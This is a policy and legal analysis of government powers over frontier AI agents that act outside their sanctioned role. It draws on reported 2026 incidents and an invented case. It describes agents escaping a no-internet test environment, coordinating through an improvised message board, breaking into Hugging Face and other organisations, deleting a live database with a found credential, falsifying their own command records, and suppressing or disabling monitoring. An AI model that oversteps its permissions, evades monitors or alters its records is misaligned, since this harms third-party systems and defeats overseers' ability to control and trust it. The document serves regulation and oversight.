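# Government oversight of a frontier AI system found acting outside its role inside a private company

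## The situation a government faces

When a private company's frontier AI system starts doing things that nobody at the company authorised, the government has to find out what is happening, stop it if necessary and hold someone responsible. Some of the legal powers it can use over the company come from new AI statutes, and others are much older. In November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, over a break-in that the company's models had carried out. He relied on public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

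### Models, agents and permission

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models. Several laws define the category by how much computing power the developer (the company that trained the model) used in training. Training produces a very large set of numbers called weights, and anyone with a copy of them and enough hardware can run the model. Switching a model off therefore means finding every running copy.

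An AI agent is a system, built on a model, that carries out tasks in several steps using tools such as a browser, a code terminal or other accounts. To do anything useful, an agent needs credentials and access, and some agents work for hours with nobody watching, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), a law firm's guide for businesses. One model can run as thousands of agents at once.

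Internal deployment means a developer uses its own model for its own work without offering it to outsiders. Some of these models never go on sale, so no customer can notice when one misbehaves.

A system acts outside its sanctioned role when it takes actions, or uses systems or data, without authorisation from the company running it. Examples include running jobs nobody approved, editing the records its supervisors use to check it, and entering another company's computers. A wrong answer or a crash does not count. The test is whether the company gave permission, whatever the system's motives. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) complains that talk of agents going "rogue" makes software sound like a disobedient employee and hides the question of how it got the power to do harm. Permission is also easier to investigate than motive, because companies leave evidence of it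 in instructions, account settings and access lists.

Loss of control is a narrower idea than an AI system acting outside its role. A United Nations scientific panel described it as a situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. An agent can act far outside its role and still stop as soon as an engineer ends the process.

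### Where the system is running

If the system misbehaves while running inside the company that developed it, that company controls the weights and logs and can act immediately, including by shutting the system down. But the company may also be the only party that knows about the misbehavior, and it has commercial reasons to keep quiet.

When a customer runs the system, the relevant records may be spread across several companies. Such a customer is a deployer, meaning a company that runs or uses an AI system built on a model, whether or not it trained the model. Brinsa describes an April 2026 incident at PocketOS, a small firm that makes software for car-rental businesses. PocketOS was using a coding agent made by the software company Cursor and running on a model from the developer Anthropic. The agent hit a problem with a credential, found a key to the firm's cloud account in an unrelated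 file, and used it to delete the storage that held the live database. PocketOS held the account and suffered the damage, Cursor had built the agent, and Anthropic had trained the model, so an investigator might need records from all three.

A company that never agreed to have the system is in a worse position. It can see an intruder's traffic without knowing whose agent is behind it, and it can lock the intruder out but cannot shut it down. Dickinson Wright lists several targets of this kind from 2026, including an Australian government website with health information. When an agent leaves its developer's network and enters another organization's servers, the evidence is divided between the developer, which has the agent's logs, and the other organization, which has the record of what the agent touched.

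### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share AI models and datasets. The published record of how this happened is unusually detailed.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the trouble started two months earlier, on 12 May, when an agent in a training run could not reach a file it needed and left a note asking for it in a shared internal software service. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the service became an improvised message board. By 26 May agents had reached the internet from runs in which OpenAI had not allowed internet access. An internal team saw some of this at about that time. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a security test and to the message board, and on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On 5 July,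 after agent traffic had knocked the service out, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, closed the routes it knew of and resumed testing on 7 July.

OpenAI's public summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), explains the decision to resume by saying that the leaders who ran the July response did not know about the message board or understand what it meant. The on-call responders had identified it eight days before. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) was harsher, concluding that OpenAI had missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

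The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents must break into software to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI ran it on an internal-only research model and on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it also sold. For the test, it switched off some of the safeguards that its commercial products carry. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and on 8 July agents stuck on such tasks set up a new message board. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and roughly 1,200 of them had used the board by 13 July, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

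Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran commands on 41 of the production workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* summarises Hugging Face's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions. The only customer content Hugging Face found the agents had reached was five datasets that appeared to relate to ExploitGym or a sister benchmark.

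Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, said that an autonomous agent system had broken in and that the company had gone to law enforcement but did not know which model was responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe. On 19 July a separate alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's research network led OpenAI to investigate. By then, agents had gained administrator access to one of its computing clusters. On 20 July OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, asked Hugging Face about them, and learned that it had already replaced two of them because of the break-in. OpenAI had made the connection nine days after its agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. It told the public on 21 July.

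Shutting the model down took longer still. OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs on 19 July, and by 23 July its staff had reported that all work with that family of models was shut down. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model at issue and its derivatives. On 29 July it found and shut down one more saved version from the same family.

Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices working out what the agents had done. METR concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. The agents had derived the answers to their tasks early on, but they expected the scorer to reject answers obtained in the wrong way, which it did not check. OpenAI puts more weight on the agents' search for ready-made solutions, though it also accepts in its summary that many agents continued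 for days after they had the right answer. On either account, the agents continued after their assigned task no longer gave them any reason to. Nobody involved alleges malice, and Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed there was none on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

METR's findings deserve a good deal of trust, partly because the investigators were open about their constraints. OpenAI limited them to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the events of May and the later takeover of OpenAI's own cluster. OpenAI could also strike non-public information from the report. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, to run the analysis. It also acknowledged that not wanting to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders had affected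 some of its judgement calls in drafting. The investigators were there by invitation and could not have compelled OpenAI to produce a document.

### Anthropic's three breaches

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, which Anthropic published on 30 July 2026, reports that Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations in six of those runs. The incidents went back to April.

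The models were doing security exercises in an environment provided by an outside firm, Irregular. Anthropic had told them they had no internet access. They did have it, because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, and they treated the real systems they came across as part of the exercise. In the most serious incident, Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. A second model, Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, halted all its cybersecurity tests that day and notified the three organisations on 27 July. Neither of the two it managed to reach had noticed anything.

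Anthropic argues that this was closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (the models' tendency to act as their developer intends). The argument is somewhat convincing for two of the models. It is weaker for Opus 4.7, which recognised that its target was real and continued, whereas an internal research model in the third incident stopped when it reached the same conclusion. The distinction matters little to a government, because neither Anthropic nor the three organisations had authorised the intrusions.

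These are the incidents that became public in detail. METR has documented dozens more across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. California's complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 loss-of-control incidents and had reported 27 publicly, according to IBTimes UK, which cautions that no court has tested the claim and that not every incident was necessarily a successful attack. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out over a problem every major laboratory has identified.

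### Five kinds of government power

A government can respond to such an event with five kinds of power, and an authority may well hold one without the others.

A government can require companies to report incidents. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident", and the European Union's AI Act requires providers to report a "serious incident". These duties can reach events that no outsider has noticed, but only if the company notices them and they fit the legal category. The Hugging Face record shows how hard it can be to say when a company has noticed. Somebody at OpenAI knew something in late May, on-call staff knew more in June, and the people in charge pieced it together on 20 July.

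Once an authority knows that something has happened, it needs a power to investigate. It can ask a company for information or legally compel the company to provide it. *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026) reports that a coalition of 15 states wrote to OpenAI on 3 August to demand transparency. A company can decline to answer such a letter. Three weeks later the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced a subpoena, a legal demand for documents, testimony or access that the recipient must obey or challenge in court.

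A government with the power to order a stop can require the company to stop running the system or to run it differently. The order may be an injunction, which a court issues and enforces with penalties for contempt. It may also come from a government department, as the June 2026 order against Anthropic did under national-security powers. Courts usually want to hear both sides before issuing an injunction. California filed its request for an injunction against OpenAI on 16 November, almost four months after OpenAI's disclosure.

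Emergency powers exist for cases that cannot wait for a hearing. An emergency order is binding immediately and reviewed afterwards. An AI incident can unfold within hours, faster than most government procedures work. California's complaint alleges that on 20 September an OpenAI agent got out of its test environment during a training run and reached an outside chatbot. According to the complaint, OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in.

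The power to punish covers fines, civil penalties and criminal prosecution. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that California wants civil penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for every violation it proves, and an order to give up profits. Because punishment comes long after the event, it can make the next company more careful but does not stop an agent that is still running.

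### An invented case

The facts of the real incidents are complicated and partly disputed, so the law is easier to follow in a hypothetical case with fixed facts.

A developer in California has annual revenue of $2 billion. It has trained a model with 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, has not released it, and uses it only for its own research. At 09:00 on a Monday, its staff discover that an agent running on the model has been acting outside its sanctioned role for nine days. The agent has run jobs that nobody approved, altered a log that its supervisors read, and entered a parcel-delivery company's servers in Texas and Ireland, where it copied 40,000 customer records. Nobody is hurt, and the damage is estimated at $3 million. The staff stop what they can find but have not yet located one of the agent's processes. At 15:00 the developer tells the parcel company about the breach.

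Most of this has a precedent. METR found that agents had falsified part of the record of their own commands in about 7% of the transcripts it assessed, though always on a small scale. According to the Associated Press, California's complaint also cites an October 2026 report in which OpenAI disclosed that its internally deployed agents could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The missing process resembles the saved version that OpenAI found six days after its staff had reported that the whole family was shut down.

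Each fact also bears on a legal question. Several laws apply only above a set level of revenue or training computation, so the case specifies both. Because the model is unreleased, rules that apply when a product is put on the market may not cover it. European law applies to the servers in Ireland, and data-protection law applies to the customer records in addition to any law about AI. Some duties begin only when there is death, serious harm or very large losses, so it matters that no one was injured and the damage was modest. Because the log was altered, an investigator cannot assume that the developer's own records are accurate, and while one process remains unlocated, the developer cannot truthfully say that the system has stopped.

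## Deciding which laws reach the system

Before a government uses a legal power against a company, it has to know which laws apply to the system. That depends mostly on who runs the system, whether the developer has released the model, where the servers, staff and victims are, and how large the company and the model are. An official can usually learn these facts in that order. The company can say in a first phone call whether the model is on sale, but perhaps only the developer knows how much computation was used to train it.

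### The facts to establish first

The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois impose duties on developers. The Illinois law covers companies that build advanced models, not those that only deploy AI tools, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. In a case like the PocketOS deletion, such a law could apply to Anthropic, which trained the model, but not to PocketOS, which only used an agent built on it. The EU AI Act also covers deployers.

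Many legal duties begin only when people outside the company get access to a model. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, trace this to product regulation, which assumes that development and use are separate stages and that the risk comes from use outside the company. An official should ask whether each model involved has been released. OpenAI ran the ExploitGym test on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sold, and on a research model, which it did not sell, so a law that applies only after release would have covered only GPT-5.6 Sol.

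The laws depend on location in different ways. Whether New York's law applies depends on where a model is developed, deployed or operating. European law can apply when a foreign developer's staff use a system in an EU office, and computer-crime law usually applies where the victim's machines are.

The size tests are based on computing power and, in the American states, revenue. A company's accounts show its revenue, but outsiders can't easily check how much computing power went into an unreleased model. Kwon and Casper point out that California has no register of covered developers, while New York requires registration. A register of companies, though, would not list the models they run internally.

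### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). The enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data) that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total, so a model can exceed the threshold months after its first training run. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a "frontier developer". A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the law's duties apply to large frontier developers.

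SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, except when the third party receives it mainly to develop or evaluate it. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model, so a developer that keeps a model to itself never has to publish a report for it.

Other duties do apply inside the company. A large frontier developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover the decision to use a model "extensively internally", the security of unreleased weights, and the risk that a model in internal use will circumvent oversight. The developer must also regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from internal use. Kwon and Casper object that the state receives summaries without the underlying test data and that the law never defines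 "extensively". Both objections are fair. A company could, for example, run a powerful model for a small research team and claim the use was not extensive.

The duty to report a critical safety incident does not depend on release either, and the state's reporting form must record whether the incident involved internal use. The definition of an incident limits this duty. Two of its four categories require death or bodily injury, and a third requires actual harm from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The fourth category requires no harm and covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. According to an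 analysis for the California State Assembly, legislators narrowed some categories to events that cause harm when they amended the bill.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. In March 2026, Governor Hochul signed amendments that aligned it with California's law and gave the state's Department of Financial Services the power to write and enforce rules (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The model threshold is again 10²⁶ operations. For large developers, the amendments also replaced a test based on computing power with California's $500 million revenue test (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). The Act applies only to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York" (IRMI, *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*).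 The words "developed" and "operating" should cover an unreleased model that a company builds or runs in the state.

Kwon and Casper found that the RAISE Act explicitly addresses internal use and, like SB 53, does not define "extensively". They wrote in January 2026, two months before Hochul signed the amendments. The internal-use duties probably survived, since the amendments were meant to match California's law, but an official should check the final text before relying on them.

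Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same two thresholds, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The state's emergency management agency administers it. Some of its most useful provisions start later. Large developers need a risk framework only from 1 January 2028, and it must provide for a review before deployment or "extensive internal use", according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The bill summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) adds that the framework must address risks from internal use. Of the three states, only Illinois requires an independent annual audit, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Illinois officials will therefore have no mandatory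 framework or audit report to judge an internal system against during 2027.

The law firm Crowell & Moring reads each of the three state laws as covering any developer whose models are accessible to users in that state (*Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*). If that is right, a company that sells one frontier model in Illinois may also owe duties there for a second model that it has not released. A company that has never released a model has no such users, so the state would need some other connection to it.

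### Internal deployment under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's computing thresholds are much lower. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives 10²³ operations as the usual sign of a general-purpose AI model. Above 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", and the company must evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk. Neither threshold depends on the company's revenue.

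Whether the Act covers a model that its developer uses only internally is still an open question. Four passages support the view that it does not:

- Article 2(1) applies the Act to companies that place an AI system on the market or put it into service. For general-purpose models it mentions only placing on the market.
- Article 2(6) exempts systems and models developed and put into service for the sole purpose of scientific research and development.
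- Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service.
- Recital 97, part of the preamble that guides interpretation, says that the duties for models should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes, as long as these are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights.

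On this view, a laboratory that uses an unreleased model only for its own research owes nothing under the Act.

Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, weighs the arguments on both sides and finds that the Act could cover most internal deployment. The Act defines "putting into service" to include supplying a system "for own use in the Union", so a developer that gives an internal agent to staff in a European office has arguably put it into service. If so, the underlying model counts as placed on the market, because recital 97 says this happens when a provider builds its model into its own AI system and puts that system into service. Most internal deployment involves such a system, because a model needs tools and permissions to do useful work. Pistillo adds that the opposite reading would oddly cover internal systems built on narrow models but not those built on the most capable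 ones.

Pistillo also reads the exemptions narrowly. On his reading, Article 2(8) stops applying once a system goes into service, even inside the company. Article 2(6) requires a "sole purpose" of scientific research, which recital 25 contrasts with product-oriented research. To tell the two apart, he borrows from the EU's chemicals regulation, which looks at the scale and purpose of the work. Training a small model in controlled conditions to study deception would be scientific, while finding ways to use processors more efficiently in training would be product-oriented. He concedes that the comparison is imperfect, because scientific projects can be enormous, as the Large Hadron Collider is, and basic research may shape a product within a year.

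Kwon and Casper likewise conclude that the Act's provisions point towards covering internal use and that the main exemption is narrow.

The Commission's position lies between the two readings. Its July 2025 guidelines treat a model as placed on the market if the company's internal use of it is essential to something the company supplies to outsiders, or if that use affects people's rights in the Union. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025) lists such internal use alongside more familiar routes to market, such as cloud services and mobile apps. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively, but the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them.

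Pistillo's argument is stronger for AI systems than for the models inside them. His best point about models rests on recital 97, but under the same recital the duties for models should "in any case" not apply to purely internal processes of the kind it describes. That exclusion seems to hold even when the company has built the model into a system. This matters in an emergency because the incident-reporting duty for systemic-risk models belongs to the model's provider. The Commission's approach fits the text best, and an official applying it must find out what the internal system was doing. An agent that runs part of a paid service is probably covered. One that helps to design the company's next model is harder to classify because the company could call the work research and the Commission could call it essential to a future product.

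Even on the broad reading, the Act applies only if someone uses the system or its output in the Union, or if the deployer is located there. A developer may therefore be outside the Act if its staff and servers are all in California and it shares none of the system's output with Europe.

### China

China's main rules on generative AI, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, have been in force since August 2023 and apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 2 excludes companies and research institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public there. A Chinese developer that ran an unreleased model only for its own research would therefore be outside these measures, however large the model, although China's general cybersecurity and data laws would still apply.

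### Federal attempts to displace state law

The United States has no general federal statute on frontier models. States are still legislating in its absence, as Keith reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* on 2 December 2026. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts, or overrides, it, so an official relying on SB 53 needs to know whether that has happened.

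So far nothing has overridden state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). President Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 then directed federal agencies to challenge state laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports. The order also told the attorney general to form a task force to bring the lawsuits, and it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.

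Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues in Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) that an executive order can send federal lawyers to court but does not repeal a state statute. The Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI Act, but Colorado replaced the law in May 2026 before any court ruled. In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement that would treat laws like Colorado's as preempted where they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme. Butler's group replied that the agency has no power to preempt state law.

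Political pressure has worked faster than litigation. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a state frontier AI bill, which then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

Only Congress can settle the matter by statute, and its proposals have become less restrictive of state law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a House draft in June, which 203 state lawmakers opposed in a joint letter. In July Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would bar states from placing any "new substantive obligations" on AI developers to disclose risks, submit to outside audits or report incidents. Such obligations are the core of the three state laws. The Act would not affect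 generally applicable law, so claims such as California's public nuisance claim against OpenAI should survive.

On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised bill that would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one. She has not released the full text. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), and any bill not passed before the new Congress meets in January will have to start again. For now SB 53 binds developers, and the New York and Illinois laws are due to take effect on schedule.

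### Laws that apply whether or not the model is released

An unreleased model can fall outside the Chinese measures, possibly outside the EU AI Act, and outside SB 53 if it is below the computing threshold. Older laws apply on grounds other than release or computing power. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits intentional access to a computer without authorisation, whatever software the intruder uses, though intent is hard to establish when an AI agent chose the target. SB 53 expressly leaves duties under other laws in place.

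Whether data-protection and cybersecurity laws apply depends on whose data or network is involved. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers organisations established in the Union that handle personal data, and some foreign ones that sell to people there or monitor their behaviour. The EU's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity covers particular sectors, including postal and courier services. After a break-in, these laws often put the most immediate duties on the victim, which held the data and ran the network. A government can use them to start an investigation, but they were not written to give it control over the intruder's model.

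### The invented case

The developer trained the model, has not released it and runs the agent itself, so there is no separate deployer to pursue.

The developer's model took 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, five times California's threshold and fifty times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The developer's revenue of $2 billion is four times California's revenue threshold, so it is a large frontier developer if it earned that much last year. SB 53 applies, including its duties on internal use. Because nobody was hurt and the damage was $3 million, the event can be a critical safety incident only under the deception category, so the altered log is the most important fact under California law.

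If the Monday falls in December 2026, the New York and Illinois laws are not yet in force. From January, New York would need to show that the developer builds or runs the model at least partly in the state, and nothing in the facts suggests it does. Illinois would have to rely on other frontier models the developer sells there, if any. China's generative AI measures do not apply, because the developer does not use this model to offer a service to the public in China.

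The EU AI Act is the hardest law to apply. The developer uses the model for research in California, and the facts include no European staff. The Commission could argue that the agent's commands on the Irish servers were output used in the Union, and that copying customer records affected people's rights, so recital 97's exclusion would not cover the model. The developer would reply that the recital concerns the work it chose to do with the model, and that it never chose to enter anyone's servers. No court has decided this question.

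Irish authorities therefore have a firmer starting point in computer-crime and data-protection law. The parcel company almost certainly has duties under the GDPR for the customer records it kept in Ireland. But the GDPR may not apply to the developer if it has no European establishment and its agent copied the records for reasons unconnected with selling to Europeans or monitoring them.

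## How the government finds out

No general US federal law requires a developer to tell the government that its AI system has acted outside its sanctioned role. The government may still hear about it from the developer, from the organisation the system broke into, or from an employee. AI laws require developers to report mostly events that kill, injure or do enormous damage, so a developer may know about a lesser incident and have no duty to report it. Cybersecurity and data-protection laws cover ordinary break-ins, but they require the victim to report them, and the victim may not have noticed anything. Anthropic found this when it contacted organisations its models had broken into.

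### Who must report, to whom and by when

Reporting duties for AI developers are recent. By July 2025, only China and the EU had adopted them for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California's took effect in January 2026.

The table shows the main duties as of December 2026. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose models. The Code of Practice is a voluntary document that developers can sign and follow to show they comply with those rules.

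| Law | What triggers a report | Who receives it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Duties of the developer** | | | |
| SB 53 (California) | A critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery |
| SB 53, urgent cases | A critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | An appropriate authority, such as the police | 24 hours after discovery |
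| SB 53, large developers only | Any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Office of Emergency Services | A summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets |
| RAISE Act (New York) | A critical safety incident | Department of Financial Services | 72 hours, from 1 January 2027 |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | A critical safety incident | State emergency management agency | Duty begins on 1 January 2027 |
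| EU AI Act, Article 55 | A serious incident involving a model with systemic risk | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay |
| EU Code of Practice, signatories only | The same, by type of harm | AI Office | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm |
| China's generative AI measures, Article 14 | Illegal content | The departments in charge | Promptly |
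| **Duties of the victim** | | | |
| GDPR (EU; the UK's version is similar) | A breach of personal data, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | Data-protection authority | 72 hours after becoming aware |
| NIS2 (EU) | A significant incident at a company in a covered sector | National cybersecurity authority | Early warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 hours, final report a month after that |
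| SEC Form 8-K (US) | A material cybersecurity incident at a listed company | Securities and Exchange Commission and the public | Four business days after the company decides the incident is material |
| CIRCIA (US), once its final rule is in force | A substantial cyber incident at a covered critical-infrastructure company | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | 72 hours; 24 hours after paying a ransom |
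| Texas data-breach law | Theft of sensitive personal information about 250 or more Texans | Texas attorney general | 30 days |
| Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act | A cyber incident affecting a critical asset | Australian Signals Directorate | 12 hours if the impact is significant, otherwise 72 hours |
| China's cybersecurity incident reporting measures | An incident graded "relatively major" or worse | Cyberspace, sector or police authorities | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most other network operators |

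The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) does not require anyone to report until CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA missed the October 2025 deadline for that rule and moved its target to May 2026, so an official should confirm that the rule is in force before expecting a report under it. NIS2 needs a similar check because it is a directive, which binds companies through national legislation. Ireland and other member states missed the October 2024 deadline for passing that legislation.

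SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report incidents, but its civil penalties apply only to large developers. The state may pass a report on to the federal government but does not have to. The enacted text in AGORA also allows the state to designate a federal reporting rule as a substitute for its own, even if that rule does not require developers to report to California.

A developer can also be the victim. OpenAI's agents took administrator control of one of the company's own computing clusters. If that had exposed European customers' personal data, the GDPR's 72-hour deadline for notifying regulators would have applied to OpenAI itself.

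### What California's definition leaves out

California's SB 53 requires developers to report stolen model weights or loss of control only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* points out, in its proposals for amending the law, that a developer often would not have to report a foreign government's theft of a frontier model's weights. The same is true of many cyberattacks by an escaped agent.

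The Hugging Face break-in was the first serious test of the definition. At a legislative hearing on 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. His office later added that SB 53 was not meant to require reports of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* attributes this partly to an exclusion for safety evaluations. But that exclusion covers only tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Some of the agents also falsified their transcripts, so there was at least an argument for reporting the incident under the deception category.

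The deception must also show "materially increased catastrophic risk", which is the harder obstacle. The Institute for Law & AI objects that no developer can make this judgement with confidence. The wording also lets the company judge its own model first, even though a finding of no increased risk means it has nothing to report.

It is also unclear from the public record whether the internal model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was trained with enough computing power to count as a frontier model. If it was not, SB 53 would have encouraged but not required OpenAI to report what the model did.

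The state may learn little even when an incident is reportable. The developer must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain" description, and whether internal use was involved. It may send an update if it learns more, but is not required to. The regular summaries of internal risk could fill part of the gap, but they cover only the assessments a developer has chosen to make.

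In August, OpenAI asked California to expand the law to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach a third party's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Governor Newsom has ordered officials to propose a definition that would cover loss of control.

### Reports to California in 2026

California has an online portal where developers and members of the public can file incident reports confidentially, according to *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, from the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). No developer's report from 2026 appears to have become public. SB 53 exempts the reports from the state's public-records law, and Cal OES does not have to publish anonymised, aggregate information about them until January 2027.

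Legislators do not know much more. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. The lack of public information is equally consistent with no reports, a few reports and widespread failure to report. The annual figures will not show whether companies are complying unless somebody can compare them with incidents known from other sources, such as the more than 80 that California alleges OpenAI described to investigators.

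### The European definition

Article 55 of the EU AI Act tells the provider of a model with systemic risk to report "serious incidents", but the Act defines that term only for AI systems. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- an infringement of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights;
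- serious harm to property or the environment.

The Institute for Law & AI applies these criteria to the Hugging Face break-in and finds that the incident may not qualify. Nobody was hurt, Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure under EU law, and nothing public points to a sufficiently serious infringement of fundamental rights. The remaining criterion is harm to property, which in the context of AI systems appears to mean physical objects, and the agents damaged none. The argument is strong on the Act's wording, but a law can define "property" more broadly. SB 53, for instance, includes intangible property.

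The Commission's guidelines for general-purpose models avoid this result. They treat "serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure" as serious incidents, and give cyberattacks and the "(self-)exfiltration" of a model's weights as examples. The institute argues that this includes attacks by the model, because "self-exfiltration" makes sense only if the model can be the attacker, though a company might reply that it means attacks on the model. The Code of Practice is clearer, because its test is whether the involvement of a company's model led, directly or indirectly, to a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI signed the Code, and its responders linked the agents to Hugging Face on 20 July, so the Code's five-day period would have ended on 25 July.

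Since neither document binds a court, a developer that ignores them is betting that the EU's judges will prefer the narrower text.

It is also unclear whether the Act covers unreleased models, such as the internal one mainly responsible for the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI had released it on 9 July, two days before the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. The institute argues that Sol's involvement was enough to trigger the duty to report, and that the report would have to describe the internal model too, because omitting it would not give the AI Office the "relevant information". This argument would not apply to an incident involving only unreleased models.

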